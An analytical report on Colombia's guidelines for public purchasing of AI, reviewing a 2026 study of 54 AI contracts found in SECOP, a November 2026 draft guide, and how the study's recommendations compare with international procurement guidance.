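Colombia Compra Eficiente published a study of AI purchasing in July 2026 and a draft guide in November. There was no sign of a final guide by early December, and the agency's deadline is the end of the year.

The deadline comes from CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), the national AI policy, usually called CONPES 4144. The council approved it on 14 February 2025, and it gives public bodies 106 tasks to complete by 2030. Under action line 6.1, Colombia Compra Eficiente must write, publish and explain legal guidelines for buying technology that includes AI, with support from the ICT ministry and the National Planning Department. The work was to start in 2025 and finish in 2026. The task description does not mention the Forum's toolkit.

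The policy describes AI as an "attribute" of the technology the state buys. The word is awkward but useful, because public bodies often get AI as a feature of another product, such as a records system with a built-in chatbot. Guidelines that covered only purchases labelled as AI would miss these purchases.

### The draft of November 2026

The draft became public on 27 November 2026. El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) described it as a guide from Colombia Compra Eficiente for using AI in state contracting. According to Semana's *Así es como el gobierno utilizará la IA para facilitar las contrataciones* (2026), it would set conditions for acquiring and using AI. Pulzo's *Colombia propone guía para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026) emphasised human supervision and transparency.

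A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is acquiring AI, while a purchasing office that has a model compare bids is using AI in contracting. CONPES 4144 called only for guidelines on acquisition. The draft is probably those guidelines, since the author, subject and timing all match, but this is unconfirmed. If so, the task continued through a change of government, because the policy dates from Gustavo Petro's presidency and the draft from Abelardo de la Espriella's.

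The draft's legal force is also unclear. Semana calls it a regulatory framework, while El Espectador calls it a guide. If it is a guide, a ministry could ignore the final version, because the agency's guides do not bind public bodies.

### The study's 54 contracts

Colombia Compra Eficiente's *Boletin Radar CP* (2026) explains that the July study was preparation for the guidelines. To find out what the state had bought, the agency searched SECOP for terms such as "machine learning", "data mining", "expert systems" and "chatbot". Bonilla Prieto and colleagues report 54 contracts directly connected with AI.

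| Year | Contracts | Value (billion pesos) | Value (million US dollars) | Average contract (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 360 |
| 2021 | 13 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 632 |
| 2022 | 11 | 16.6 | 4.2 | 1,511 |
| 2023 | 4 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 2,162 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 931 |
| 2025 | 7 | 19.7 | 4.9 | 2,811 |

The dollar figures assume a round rate of 4,000 pesos to the dollar. The state spent about 17 million dollars in six years, which is very little for a country of Colombia's size. Even in 2025, the highest year, the contracts came to 0.0038 per cent of the national budget.

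The study's stated period is 2020 to 2024, but its charts run to 2025. It gives no cut-off date for 2025, so the figures for that year may be incomplete. Its table and chart also differ for 2020 and 2021. The chart is probably right, because its total of 66,861 million pesos matches the breakdown by department, whereas the total in the text (67,149 million) matches the table.

Bonilla Prieto and colleagues attribute the peak in 2022 partly to the recovery from the pandemic, the fall in 2023 to a weak economy, and the rise in 2025 to a new national policy, CONPES 4144. This reads too much into the data. There were only four to 13 contracts a year, so one large purchase can create or remove a trend. The number of contracts fell from 12 to seven in 2025, even though the new policy was supposed to encourage them.

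### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search makes two kinds of error, and the study does not estimate how common either is. The search misses contracts that describe what a system does without naming the technique, such as one for a "claims management platform" that contains a predictive model. It also picks up contracts that mention a fashionable term but are for something else. The purchases that Bonilla Prieto and colleagues describe include business-intelligence software for the armed forces, drones for aerial surveys and training in data science, and probably not all of these are AI. The agency could have measured both errors by having people read a random sample of technology contracts, including ones that the search had rejected.

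SECOP may also be an incomplete source. According to the agency's figures, only about 40 per cent of Colombian public contracting by value goes through electronic platforms. Public bodies may record other contracts in SECOP afterwards, but probably with less searchable detail.

Some evidence suggests that the true number is higher. Researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá keep a register of about 400 automated decision systems in the Colombian public sector. The two counts measure different things, since some of these systems are simple sets of rules, some predate 2020, and public bodies may have built many themselves, as they did in Brazil. One contract can also cover several systems. But even if the state had bought only a quarter of the 400, the total would be about 100 systems, nearly twice the number of contracts in the study.

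In a separate search, Bonilla Prieto and colleagues found 1,130 service contracts connected with AI, worth 764 billion pesos (about 190 million dollars), more than 11 times as much as the 54 purchases. They interpret these as contracts for specialist staff and conclude that the state mostly hires people to work on AI instead of buying it. They may be right, but the average contract is worth about 676 million pesos, which seems high for one specialist's time. Some of the contracts are probably with companies, or for larger projects in which AI plays a small part.

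If the state does rely mainly on hired specialists, purchasing guidelines will cover only part of its AI. A contractor who builds a model inside a ministry can create the same risks as a supplier who sells one, but the ministry may have no tender terms in which to require tests or documentation.

### How public bodies chose their suppliers

Direct contracting accounted for 47.8 per cent of the value of the 54 contracts. Another 25 per cent went through the special regimes of bodies outside the general statute, and 10.5 per cent through direct contracting with several offers. Public tender, the general rule in Colombian law, does not appear in the breakdown.

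Bonilla Prieto and colleagues blame the small number of qualified suppliers as well as the lack of legal guidelines. However, only 11 of the 54 contracts were direct awards. These averaged 2.9 billion pesos, against about 0.8 billion for the rest, so public bodies avoided competition mainly in their largest purchases. The study does not separate the direct awards by legal exception. Agreements between public bodies raise different concerns from awards to a sole supplier, and a guide would need different advice for each.

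About a tenth of the money went through reverse auctions, where buyers could not have scored explainability or unequal error rates.

Public bodies also seem unsure what kind of contract they are signing. They classified contracts worth 38 billion pesos, more than half the total, as "other". Consultancy contracts came to only about one billion pesos, which suggests that few bodies paid consultants to assess feasibility before buying. Bodies can do that work with their own staff, but the study finds such skills scarce.

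### The obstacles

The study identifies legal, financial and infrastructure obstacles to AI purchasing. The legal obstacle is uncertainty about selection methods and contract types. National policies and Joint Directive 007 contain a good deal about responsible AI but little about how to organise a purchase.

The financial obstacle is the cost of buying and maintaining these systems, which local governments have the most difficulty paying. In 2025, national bodies signed contracts worth 19 billion pesos, while local bodies signed only 0.67 billion pesos' worth. Bogotá accounts for about four-fifths of the contracts' value over the whole period, partly because national bodies have their headquarters there. Antioquia, the department whose capital is Medellín, accounts for most of the rest.

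The argument about infrastructure is weaker. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues infer from low spending outside Bogotá and Antioquia that other departments lack the necessary technology, and then use that lack to explain the low spending. They may well be right, but the contract data cannot establish it. A poor municipality might have adequate computers and no use for a predictive model, or it might use free tools that require no contract. A survey of officials or an inventory of their systems would be better evidence.

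### The recommendations beside the Forum's guidelines

Bonilla Prieto and colleagues recommend that the future guidelines specify which selection methods and contract types suit AI, when direct contracting is lawful, and what criteria officials can use to score bids. They also want clauses on risk, data protection, intellectual property, knowledge transfer and audits. For local governments, they propose shared funding, technical help and regional innovation laboratories. They also want legislation in the longer term.

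Much of this overlaps with the Forum's ten guidelines, but also with other models the study reviews. The European Commission published model contract clauses for AI in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The British guidance of 2020 covers purchases from planning to the end of the system's life.

| Forum guideline | Closest recommendation in the study | Similar advice elsewhere |
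|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the problem | Functional specifications, but no competition between different solutions | British guidance |
| 2. State the benefit and assess risks | Risk analysis during planning, with levels of risk | British guidance, EU law |
| 3. Follow national strategies | Governance systems that set spending priorities | British guidance |
| 4. Refer to relevant laws | Binding rules specific to AI purchases | EU law |
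| 5. Check access to data | Only a clause on data protection and intellectual property | British guidance, EU clauses |
| 6. Disclose gaps and bias in data | None | British guidance, EU clauses |
| 7. Form a mixed team | More technical skills in public bodies, but no team for each purchase | British guidance |
| 8. Require documentation and explanation | Wider use of Directive 007's transparency standards | British guidance, EU clauses |
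| 9. Continue testing and training | Clauses on supervision, audits and knowledge transfer | British guidance, EU clauses |
| 10. Attract suppliers and avoid lock-in | More competition, but nothing on early market talks or open licences | British guidance |

The recommendations are weakest on data. They include no advice for officials to check before a tender whether they have suitable data, or to tell bidders what is wrong with it. This is surprising because the study describes the São Paulo hospital that had to organise its data before it could make good use of AI, and its summary of the British guidance includes a data assessment. The final guidelines could include a short data checklist for the preparatory studies.

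They go further than the Forum did on selection methods and contract types. The Forum wrote for governments in general, so it could not tell a Colombian official whether to hold a tender or a merit contest. That advice may be the most useful to an official who fears an investigation.

### Influence or a common source?

European influence is the easiest to establish, because Bonilla Prieto and colleagues say that Colombia should take account of the EU's rules, especially their classification of AI uses by risk. Their list of contract clauses also resembles the European Commission's list, which covers risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity.

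The Forum's influence is much harder to detect. The study devotes one page to the toolkit and five to the British guidance. It does not mention a Colombian pilot or cite the toolkit in its recommendations. Since staff from the UK's Office for AI helped write the Forum's guidelines, an idea that appears in both texts could have reached Colombia through either. Features found only in the Forum's toolkit, such as the workbook's eight risk questions or its matrix of data storage and understanding, would be better evidence, but the recommendations include none of them.

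Some of the similarities could have arisen without a foreign source. Any procurement agency that saw nearly half the money go to direct awards would probably recommend more competition, and the advice on transparency explicitly builds on Directive 007, which is Colombian.

The study also mentions IEEE 3119-2025, a standard by the engineering association IEEE for buying AI and automated decision systems, but only as an example in a passage on the OECD's advice. The study does not describe the standard's contents, so there is no reason to think that it shaped the recommendations.

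A less obvious model is the audit guide that Ecuador's competition authority wrote for its own AI tools. It starts with an inventory of the tools, followed by checks on their documents, security, human supervision and risks. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues suggest that buyers could turn such criteria into technical requirements, so that a system can be audited from the start. This is more practical than most of their formal recommendations, and a public body could do it without waiting for new rules.

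New legislation may take a long time. Congress had shelved five earlier bills on AI and related data questions, and two more were awaiting their first Senate debate in October 2025. The agency could act faster by adding an AI annex to its binding standard tender documents, an option the study's recommendations leave out. Directive 007 already obliges public bodies to include transparency clauses in contracts for algorithmic systems, and an annex based on the European clauses could give them a common wording. The agency would first have to adapt the European clauses because they rely on legal categories that Colombian law does not have.
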